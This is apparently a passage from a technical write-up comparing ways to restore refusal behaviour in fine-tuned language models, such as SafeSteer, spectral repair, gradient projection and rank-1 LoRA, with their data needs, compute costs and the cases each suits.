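| *SafeSteer* | 100 harmful requests for training, plus 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts to prepare the teacher | Eight generated replies per request, with the teacher running alongside | The model can already refuse |
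| Spectral repair | None | Minutes on one GPU | The damage lies in weak directions, and the original weights are available |

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, training with general data mixed in took 4 hours and 5 minutes, longer than training with projection, because the model had to process about six times as many tokens. But projection needs extra memory, since each reference direction has as many numbers as the model has weights.

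For a reasoning model, rank-1 LoRA is the obvious method to try first, because it takes little compute and has the most direct evidence. For an ordinary chat model, the evidence is stronger for gradient projection or *SafeSteer*. Sun and colleagues tested gradient projection on models that initially gave unsafe replies much more often than those used to test *SafeSteer*, so their results are more relevant to a model that still often gives unsafe replies. *SafeSteer* needs far less data but has only been shown to improve models that already refuse well.
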